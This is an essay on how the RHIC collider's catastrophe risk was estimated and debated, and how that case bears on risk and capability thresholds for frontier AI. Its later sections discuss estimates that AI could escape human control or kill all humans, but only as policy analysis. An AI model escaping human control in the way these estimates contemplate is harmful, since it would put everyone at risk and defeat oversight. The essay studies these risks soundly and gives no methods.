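| One in a trillion, 10⁻¹² | 2,000 times too high | 2 times too high | a million times too high |
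| Radiation policy, present lives, 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 million times too high | 2,000 times too high | a billion times too high |
| Radiation policy, future lives, 10⁻²² | 2×10¹³ times too high | 2×10¹⁰ times too high | 10¹⁶ times too high |

The only bound that meets any of the limits is the one that relies on the Brookhaven reviewers' opinions about how strangelets form.

An older limit is much higher. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, a physicist who had led part of the American atomic bomb project. She reported that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of a global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. The fear was that the bomb would set off a runaway nuclear reaction in the air or the oceans.

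Kent could find no basis for the number. The Los Alamos report on the subject gave physical reasons why such a reaction would not spread, but no probability and nothing from which to calculate one. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe, who had worked on the original problem, suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large". Compton never corrected Buck's account, however, so Kent inferred that Compton did regard three in a million as roughly the highest risk anyone should accept, in the middle of a world war. The figure is therefore evidence of Compton's tolerance for risk rather than an estimate of the danger from the bomb.

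### Counting the benefits

None of these limits accounts for an experiment's possible benefits. Kent conceded that RHIC could contribute to a discovery that saved many lives, and that the chance of this, though small, might well exceed 10⁻¹⁵. But he thought the example of 120 certain deaths already allowed for benefits, because people would reject the collider on those terms even knowing its purpose. Anyone defending RHIC by its benefits would also have to argue that the risk was worth taking, whereas its defenders had presented the risk as negligible.

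Richard Posner, a US federal appeals judge, attempted a full cost-benefit calculation in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. Johnson (2009) set out the figures in *The Black Hole Case*. Posner valued each of six billion lives at $50,000 and doubled the total to allow for future people. This put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion, or about $500 trillion after discounting. With a one-in-ten-million chance of disaster each year for ten years, the expected loss was $500 million. He estimated the benefits of the research at $2.1 billion and the cost of building and running RHIC at $1.7 billion, which left a net loss of $100 million.

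Posner admitted that he had plucked the underlying benefit, $250 million a year, "out of the air", though he thought it generous. Johnson, a law professor, showed how little it takes to reverse the answer. He raised the benefit to $350 million a year, cut the value of a life to $35,000 and got a net gain of $1.1 billion. (He seems to have left out the doubling for future people, which would reduce the gain to about $950 million.)

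Johnson objected mainly to the value Posner put on a life. Studies of the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs suggest about $5 million. Posner used a hundredth of that because he thought people demand disproportionately little for accepting very small risks. Johnson replied that a death is equally bad however unlikely it was beforehand, so the discount builds a common error into the calculation.

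The choice of probability matters just as much. Kapusta notes that Posner cited the CERN group for an annual risk below one in five million, which is the group's pessimistic limit for a slow disaster. If Posner had used the group's main bound, his expected loss would have been $10 million and RHIC would have had a net benefit of $390 million. Valuing each life at $5 million would then have turned that benefit into a net loss of about $600 million. Both calculations treat an upper limit on the risk as the actual risk. Cost-benefit analysis makes these choices visible, but in this case it gives no way to choose between them.

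Calogero warned that excessive prudence could impede science, and some of Kent's colleagues told him that his strict criteria would halt many other human activities. Kent called this defeatism. He thought that more theoretical work, perhaps with cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have lowered RHIC's bounds a great deal. He accepted that some interesting experiments might have to wait or never take place, and said that policymakers should reconsider a limit if it proved impossible to apply consistently. His answer is reasonable for a collider, where a delay means lost time and money, but it applies less clearly to research that might save lives.

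### Who should judge

Compton also openly described settling such a question alone. In 1942 he approved building the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a football field at the University of Chicago, without telling the university's president. He later explained that the president would have had to refuse, "And this answer would have been wrong." Johnson uses the episode to show how readily experts may take a decision away from the people it puts at risk.

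Posner thought the Brookhaven committee was too close to the experiment because, by his account, each of its four members either planned to take part in RHIC or wanted its results for his own theoretical work. Martin Rees, whose estimate of cosmic-ray collisions the committee had used, wrote that the theorists "seemed to have aimed to reassure the public". Kapusta defended the committee, saying that, to his knowledge, the two experimentalists had never worked in the same collaboration and the two theorists had never written a paper together. He added that physicists enjoy finding fault with one another's calculations. This shows that the members were fairly independent of one another, but it doesn't answer Posner's complaint that they all wanted the collider to run.

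Calogero acknowledged that the people who know most about an experiment are often those keenest to see its results. He proposed appointing a blue team to assess the danger as objectively as it could, and a red team to try to prove, with sound scientific arguments, that the experiment was dangerous. The teams would then compare their reasoning. As he understood it, something similar happens with nuclear power stations, where the company planning the plant organises one team and the authority licensing it organises the other. He regarded all the work on RHIC up to then as blue-team work.

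Kent had in effect served as a one-man red team, and the reviewers changed their report after hearing from him. (CERN supported his work financially, so money from an interested laboratory does not always produce a convenient answer.) But his criticism came after the first report had reassured the public. He wanted institutions to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and to have experts with no stake in the experiment investigate the risk well in advance. Calogero likewise wanted the assessment done before a laboratory had spent so much that cancelling would be painful, whereas Brookhaven's committee reported after the collider was built.

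Opposing teams can improve the evidence, but somebody still has to decide. Calogero pointed out that American institutions would decide about RHIC although the whole world shared the risk. He wanted scientists to have the main influence because most citizens find very small probabilities hard to judge. But he thought scientists would lose that influence if they put public relations ahead of candour. Some of his colleagues in particle physics wanted outsiders to leave collider safety to them, yet insisted on oversight of biologists who manipulated genes.

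Posner proposed that Congress create a federal board to review research in fields such as high-energy physics and forbid any project that posed an undue risk to human survival. Kapusta had some sympathy for letting two camps argue the case, as lawyers do, and he welcomed Posner's idea of training more lawyers in science. He himself proposed that physicists communicate better with the public. Better communication might have prevented some of the alarm in the summer of 1999, when Wilczek raised the subject of strangelets to dismiss it, but it would not have corrected the "comfortable margin of error", which was a mistake in the analysis.

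### Wagner's lawsuits and the case for court review

Walter Wagner, whose letter to Scientific American helped to start the controversy, sued the Department of Energy in San Francisco in May 1999, two months before the magazine printed the letter. He asked for an order to stop the collider because of the "risk of death". The government claimed sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody may sue the United States without its consent. Kimball Hansen, a retired astronomer, gave evidence in the case that the CERN group's supernova argument was "wholly faulty". Wagner filed a second suit in New York in March 2000 under the National Environmental Policy Act, and the court dismissed it within about ten weeks on procedural grounds connected with the first suit. Neither court ruled on whether the risk was acceptable.

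Johnson argues that this was a predictable result of American law. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets courts review what agencies do, but Congress wrote it mainly for agencies that make rules and settle disputes, and judges disagree about how far it extends to other activities. The Federal Tort Claims Act provides only for compensation after an injury, which would be useless after a catastrophe that ended the world. The environmental law that Wagner relied on requires an agency to study a project's effects, but once the agency has done so properly, it may go ahead however dangerous the project is.

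When Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, it gave the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission authority over commercial nuclear power but very little over the government's own research. The Department of Energy inherited the authority to regulate itself. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission task force later recommended outside regulation to remove the conflict of interest, but the proposal stalled.

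Johnson contrasts this with how the government treats private companies. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration often consider action when a product or pollutant poses a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. The Department of Energy started RHIC after its reviewers had said they were comfortable with an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth. The comparison is inexact, because the first figure is an estimate of the risk to an exposed individual, while the second is an upper limit on a risk that may be zero. The reviewers had also lowered that limit to one in 100,000 by the time the collisions began. Johnson notes, too, that regulators sometimes accept individual risks of around one in 10,000, particularly where the benefits are large. Still, a private company could not have settled the matter by appointing its own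 reviewers.

He therefore wants courts to hear claims that an agency's research could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Laboratory staff share the danger with everyone else but receive far more of the benefit, so they may rationally accept a risk that is bad for society. Judges have no such interest, and lawyers on each side can demand documents and question experts. In a partial precedent from 1946, a federal appeals court ordered a coal company to stop removing the pillars that held up its mine because a railway ran overhead, even though the court thought a disaster not very probable.

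Courts are poorly equipped for a dispute about particle physics. In his earlier article, Johnson points out that a judge might hold a hearing on a temporary ban only ten days after a suit begins, and that almost every expert witness would fear for either their livelihood or their life. Under one common test, a plaintiff needs only to raise "serious questions" if refusing a ban would do far more harm than granting it. The end of the world would be worse than any delay to an experiment, so a court that applied this test generously could stop a lot of harmless research.

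Johnson argues that judges should examine how the scientists reached their conclusion, including whether they had a stake in it and how likely they were to be wrong. A judge could have done this for RHIC, because finding the error in the claim of "a comfortable margin" takes arithmetic but no particle physics. The judge would still have had to choose a limit on the acceptable probability, and the proposed limits ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻²² a year.

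## Use of the case in writing on existential risk and AI risk thresholds

Calogero, Kent and Johnson quote Glashow and Wilson directly. Later writers on existential risk and AI who took lessons from the episode relied instead on the RHIC safety reports and Kent's criticism of them, but they raised the same concerns as Glashow and Wilson. Glashow and Wilson had found it reassuring that somebody had bothered to calculate the risk, and some of these writers asked how much reassurance a calculation can give.

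### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a report which puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion is assuming that its own reasoning is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is sound. The second term covers the possibility that the theory, the model or the arithmetic is wrong.

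In their first example, the report's figure is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. If more reliable reviewers reduced the chance of a flaw to one in ten thousand, the total would still be about one in ten million, almost all of it from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Improving the report's figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion would then lower the total by only 1 per cent.

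One in ten thousand is a generous assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers would be retracted if all journals faced the same scrutiny as leading ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get a drug dose wrong 1 to 2 per cent of the time. Theories and models also fail. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

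The argument in the CERN paper on RHIC takes about 30 steps to reach its limit of 2×10⁻⁹ a year. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, more than a million times the limit.

For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues calculated a limit on the probability of disaster from an acceptable number of deaths. In their example, 1,000 expected deaths are acceptable in a world of 6.5 billion people, so the total probability of disaster must stay below 1.5×10⁻⁷. If the safety argument has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought that assuming such a low figure without a substantive argument would be overly bold. Kent guessed that ten deaths would be tolerable, which would make the requirement a hundred times stricter.

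The history of the RHIC reports supports half of this reasoning. Errors were common. The Brookhaven reviewers got their black-hole ratio wrong by more than ten powers of ten, and both groups misdescribed their margins of safety. Ord and colleagues add a flaw that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found in 2005, five years after RHIC started running. The argument from the Earth's survival ignored the fact that only survivors can make such an argument. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year. But none of these errors had masked a real danger. A flawed argument for safety can have a true conclusion, and the theory of strangelets gave independent reasons to think RHIC was safe. Ord and colleagues asked for substantive arguments of this kind, although nobody has turned these into a reliable numerical estimate of the risk.

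Adding independent arguments is also their main remedy, because a disaster could then happen only if every argument failed. For this reason, they praised a 2008 study by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. It argues that such black holes would evaporate, that any that did not would probably keep an electric charge, and that even if both claims were wrong, the survival of dense stars would rule out black holes that could consume the Earth quickly.

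Ord and colleagues also considered whether their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. They replied that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. The strangelet risk differed from the pencil example because it had a mechanism.

### Inquiry or public relations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, was more interested in how the Brookhaven reviewers approached their task. In 2008 he compared their review with a 1946 Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The three wrote in secret for other scientists, worked through the calculations, labelled their guesses as guesses, and conceded at the end that a more complicated kind of burning might still sustain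 itself. The Brookhaven review opens with its conclusions in plain language and puts most of the physics in appendices.

Yudkowsky called the Brookhaven review "a work of public relations", because everyone involved had known beforehand what it was supposed to conclude. He wasn't afraid of the collider and found the cosmic-ray argument fairly convincing. He worried that scientists would get used to treating extinction risks as public misunderstandings. He blamed their incentives, since scientists who admit to any danger put their field's funding at risk, and concluded that an honest assessment would have to stay classified for fifty years.

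His description of the incentives is plausible, but he contrasts the documents too sharply. In their revision, the Brookhaven reviewers also admitted a gap, because Kent had been able to read the first version. A classified report might have been more candid, but Kent could not have corrected it, and the public would have had no part in deciding whether to accept the risk.

AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, written in late 2023, compares RHIC with the first atomic bomb, early genetic engineering, messages to extraterrestrials, and AI. The genetic engineering case differs most from RHIC because the biologists had no theory from which to calculate the danger. So in 1974 a committee under Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year, a conference at Asilomar in California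 let most of the work resume under strict guidelines, which regulators relaxed as evidence of safety built up. Berg later said that the committee had overestimated the risks but had been sensible to choose caution when it had no data.

AI Impacts noticed that some scientists called for a pause in each of the three cases where they could not agree on the size of the risk. It also compared proposed limits on risk, including Compton's and Kent's. The highest came from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that he might accept a risk from AI as high as 2 per cent if the AI would answer humanity's greatest questions. AI Impacts listed the CERN group's 2×10⁻⁸ as a risk the group considered acceptable, although it was only an upper bound on the risk. Aaronson's figure is a million times higher, and he was describing a risk that might be real.

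### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The debate about RHIC never produced an agreed limit on risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found a similar gap among companies building the most advanced AI systems. These companies accept some risk to the public when they release a model, but they did not appear to have said how much was too much. Several had instead published capability thresholds, which are abilities that trigger extra safeguards or a halt, such as the ability to give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon.

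A risk threshold sets a maximum likelihood for harm of a given severity. Other industries have long used such limits. American aviation regulators say that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators call a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

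For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable likelihood ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year across industries and countries, or between a thousandth and a hundred-millionth of an expected death annually. Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ for a global catastrophe equals about six millionths of an expected death, which is within that range. His limit therefore looks less unusual when compared with regulators' practice than with his own guess about public opinion, although regulators usually apply their limits to one facility or activity at a time.

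Koessler and colleagues describe two ways to use a risk threshold. A company can estimate a model's risk, compare it with the threshold, and add safeguards until the estimate is low enough. Or it can use the risk threshold to set a capability threshold. It first maps the ways an ability could lead to harm, such as biological knowledge being used to build a weapon that kills people. It then works out how capable a model would have to be before the estimated risk exceeded the risk threshold, and requires safeguards from that point.

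They recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds for now, because testing what a model can do is much easier than estimating how much harm will follow. But they don't regard capability as an adequate substitute for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. A risk threshold gives a reason for putting the line in one place rather than another. Setting one beforehand also makes it harder for a company to decide later that whatever risk it has estimated is acceptable. But a risk threshold also gives the company a motive to produce a low estimate, so they suggest using outside assessors or having regulators check the estimates. They consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limit.

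### The European code and the "Compton constant"

In July 2025 the European Union adopted much of the capability-based approach. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their safety obligations under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary, but a developer that signs it must define measurable tiers of risk based mainly on capabilities, explain why those tiers keep the risk acceptable, and proceed only if the model passes with a margin of safety.

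The margin must allow for weaknesses in the assessment and take into account how accurate similar assessments have been. Developers must therefore allow for the chance that their own argument is wrong, which is close to what Ord and colleagues wanted. They must also give regulators a detailed justification for going ahead and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Engineers in other industries call a structured argument of this kind a safety case, and Koessler and colleagues had suggested that regulators use safety cases to check companies' estimates.

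The code's acceptance rules set no numerical limit. Developers must estimate the probability and severity of each harm but may do so in words, and one of the code's examples of an adequate format includes "probability: unlikely". Glashow and Wilson had objected to that word. The example pairs it with a rating for impact, and verbal ratings may be honest where nobody can defend a number. But "unlikely" could describe a risk of one in five or one in a billion, and the tolerable number of deaths depends on the probability.

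CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose their own acceptable level of risk, but that fixing it in advance stops them from adjusting it just before a release. This achieves part of what Kent wanted for colliders, but he also wanted people with no stake in the experiment to investigate the risk. The code provides for outside evaluators, though a developer may instead explain why it didn't use them. Regulators need enough expertise to check these judgements. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting supported expanding the European AI safety unit to 100 staff.

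Others want a numerical estimate of the risk. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that Tegmark and three of his students at MIT had proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark put the danger from a highly advanced AI at 90 per cent. He told the newspaper, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'." Glashow and Wilson made nearly the same complaint about the word "unlikely".

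The name is an awkward choice because the origin of Compton's own figure is doubtful. The newspaper also gives that figure as one in three million, while Buck's interview gives it as three in one million, which is nine times as high. A Compton constant would only be an estimate, so companies or regulators would still need a limit to compare it with, and AI Impacts found few attempts to set one.

### Estimates for AI beside the collider bounds

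In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher's resignation over the danger of superintelligence drew wide attention to estimates of the risk from AI. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported that the researcher's colleague Evan Hubinger considered current risks low but saw a 10 per cent chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years without proper safeguards. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gave the figure as more than 10 per cent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected estimates from other prominent people that month, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the median answers from its 2023 survey of AI researchers.

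| Source of the figure | What it describes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven reviewers, revised lunar bounds | Upper limit over RHIC's ten years | 2×10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ |
| CERN group, main bound | Upper limit over RHIC's ten years | 2×10⁻⁸ |
| Two self-described AI optimists | Catastrophic AI takeover | about 1% |
| AI researchers, 2023 median | Human extinction or something similar | 5% (10% on one wording) |
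| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans within ten years | 10% or more |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | Existential catastrophe | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Catastrophic outcome | 10–25% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | Existential catastrophe | 99.99% |

Even the optimists' 1 per cent is 500,000 times the CERN group's main bound. However, the AI figures are best guesses rather than upper bounds, and the two sets of figures cover different outcomes and periods. Most of the same people would presumably give a larger number if asked for an upper bound on the risk from AI. A 10 per cent chance of extinction amounts to about 800 million expected deaths, compared with the 120 that Kent thought would have stopped RHIC.

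### How far the analogy holds

Developers of advanced AI have no evidence comparable to the Moon's survival. By the reviewers' count, cosmic rays had already produced collisions like RHIC's some 10²⁸ times, but no machine more capable than people has ever occurred in nature. The harmless record of earlier AI systems is a poor substitute. By the formula used for the Moon, a thousand models without a catastrophe would only suggest a risk below about one in a thousand for each model, and only for models of the same kind. A new model is more capable than its predecessors, and that is the difference that matters most. Physicists also disagreed over whether collisions on the Moon were a fair substitute for collisions at RHIC, but they could at least compare energies and nuclei. The European code relaxes some requirements for models that developers can show to be "similarly safe or safer" than a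 reference model, which makes sense for small changes but helps little with a large advance.

AI developers also lack a theory that implies the disaster is improbable. Nuclear physics gave separate reasons to doubt each of the four conditions for a dangerous strangelet. AI Impacts observes that researchers have no agreed method for calculating extinction risk and no theory of intelligence as well established as nuclear physics. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. This is reassuring, but it becomes less so as the systems improve, because it depends on what they cannot yet do.

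Experts on strangelets agreed that RHIC was safe and disagreed mainly over how to prove it, whereas experts on AI disagree over whether the danger is real. Some who consider it substantial are building the technology. This difference also changes how the argument of *Probing the Improbable* applies to AI. Ord and colleagues note that a possible flaw in the reasoning behind a risk estimate matters most when the estimate is tiny, and that it might only move an estimate of 10 per cent to 10.001 per cent. Their argument therefore has little bearing on Amodei's or Hinton's figures, but it matters a great deal for any company that claims to have shown that its next model is almost certainly safe.

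Control over the activity differs too. One government agency ran RHIC and could have kept it switched off, whereas a company that delays an AI model may only let a competitor go first. Koessler and colleagues warn that if each company counts only the risk it adds to what its rivals will do anyway, all of them may behave recklessly. A limit on the risk one company adds could then leave the total risk far too high.

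The questions about who must prove what apply more easily to AI. Brookhaven's critics could not show that RHIC was dangerous, but Glashow and Wilson thought the laboratory still owed the public an answer. The case for putting this burden on AI developers is stronger, since many experts in the field consider the danger serious. Posner's complaint about the Brookhaven committee also applies, because a company that tests its own product has far more money at stake than four physicists did. The confusion over the "comfortable margin of error" shows why a limit is more useful if it is set before an assessment than after it, because without one, reviewers can describe almost any result as comfortable.

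### Whether the numbers are good enough to use

Many people reject probabilities of AI catastrophe as a basis for policy. Hinton, whose own estimate is among those most often quoted, told CNN that anybody who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". Axios also says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Published estimates run from very small to near certainty, and Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, considers a catastrophe far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports another objection, that speculation about extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

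Koessler and colleagues accept much of the objection about reliability. Developers have little data from past incidents, have a poor understanding of why their systems fail, and know less than governments about who might misuse them. A strict rule based on such estimates could block a harmless model or allow a dangerous one, and a company could choose its assumptions to get the answer it wanted. So they would use risk estimates to inform decisions but not to determine them.

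Unreliable estimates are a good reason not to base a rule on the difference between 5 and 10 per cent, but a weaker reason to disregard the risk. The optimists' 1 per cent would have to be more than 3,000 times too high for the risk to satisfy even Compton's wartime limit, and nobody has shown whether it is. Capability thresholds do not avoid the problem, because a company that sets one has to judge what risk remains below it. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mainly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and seldom asked how likely that harm was.
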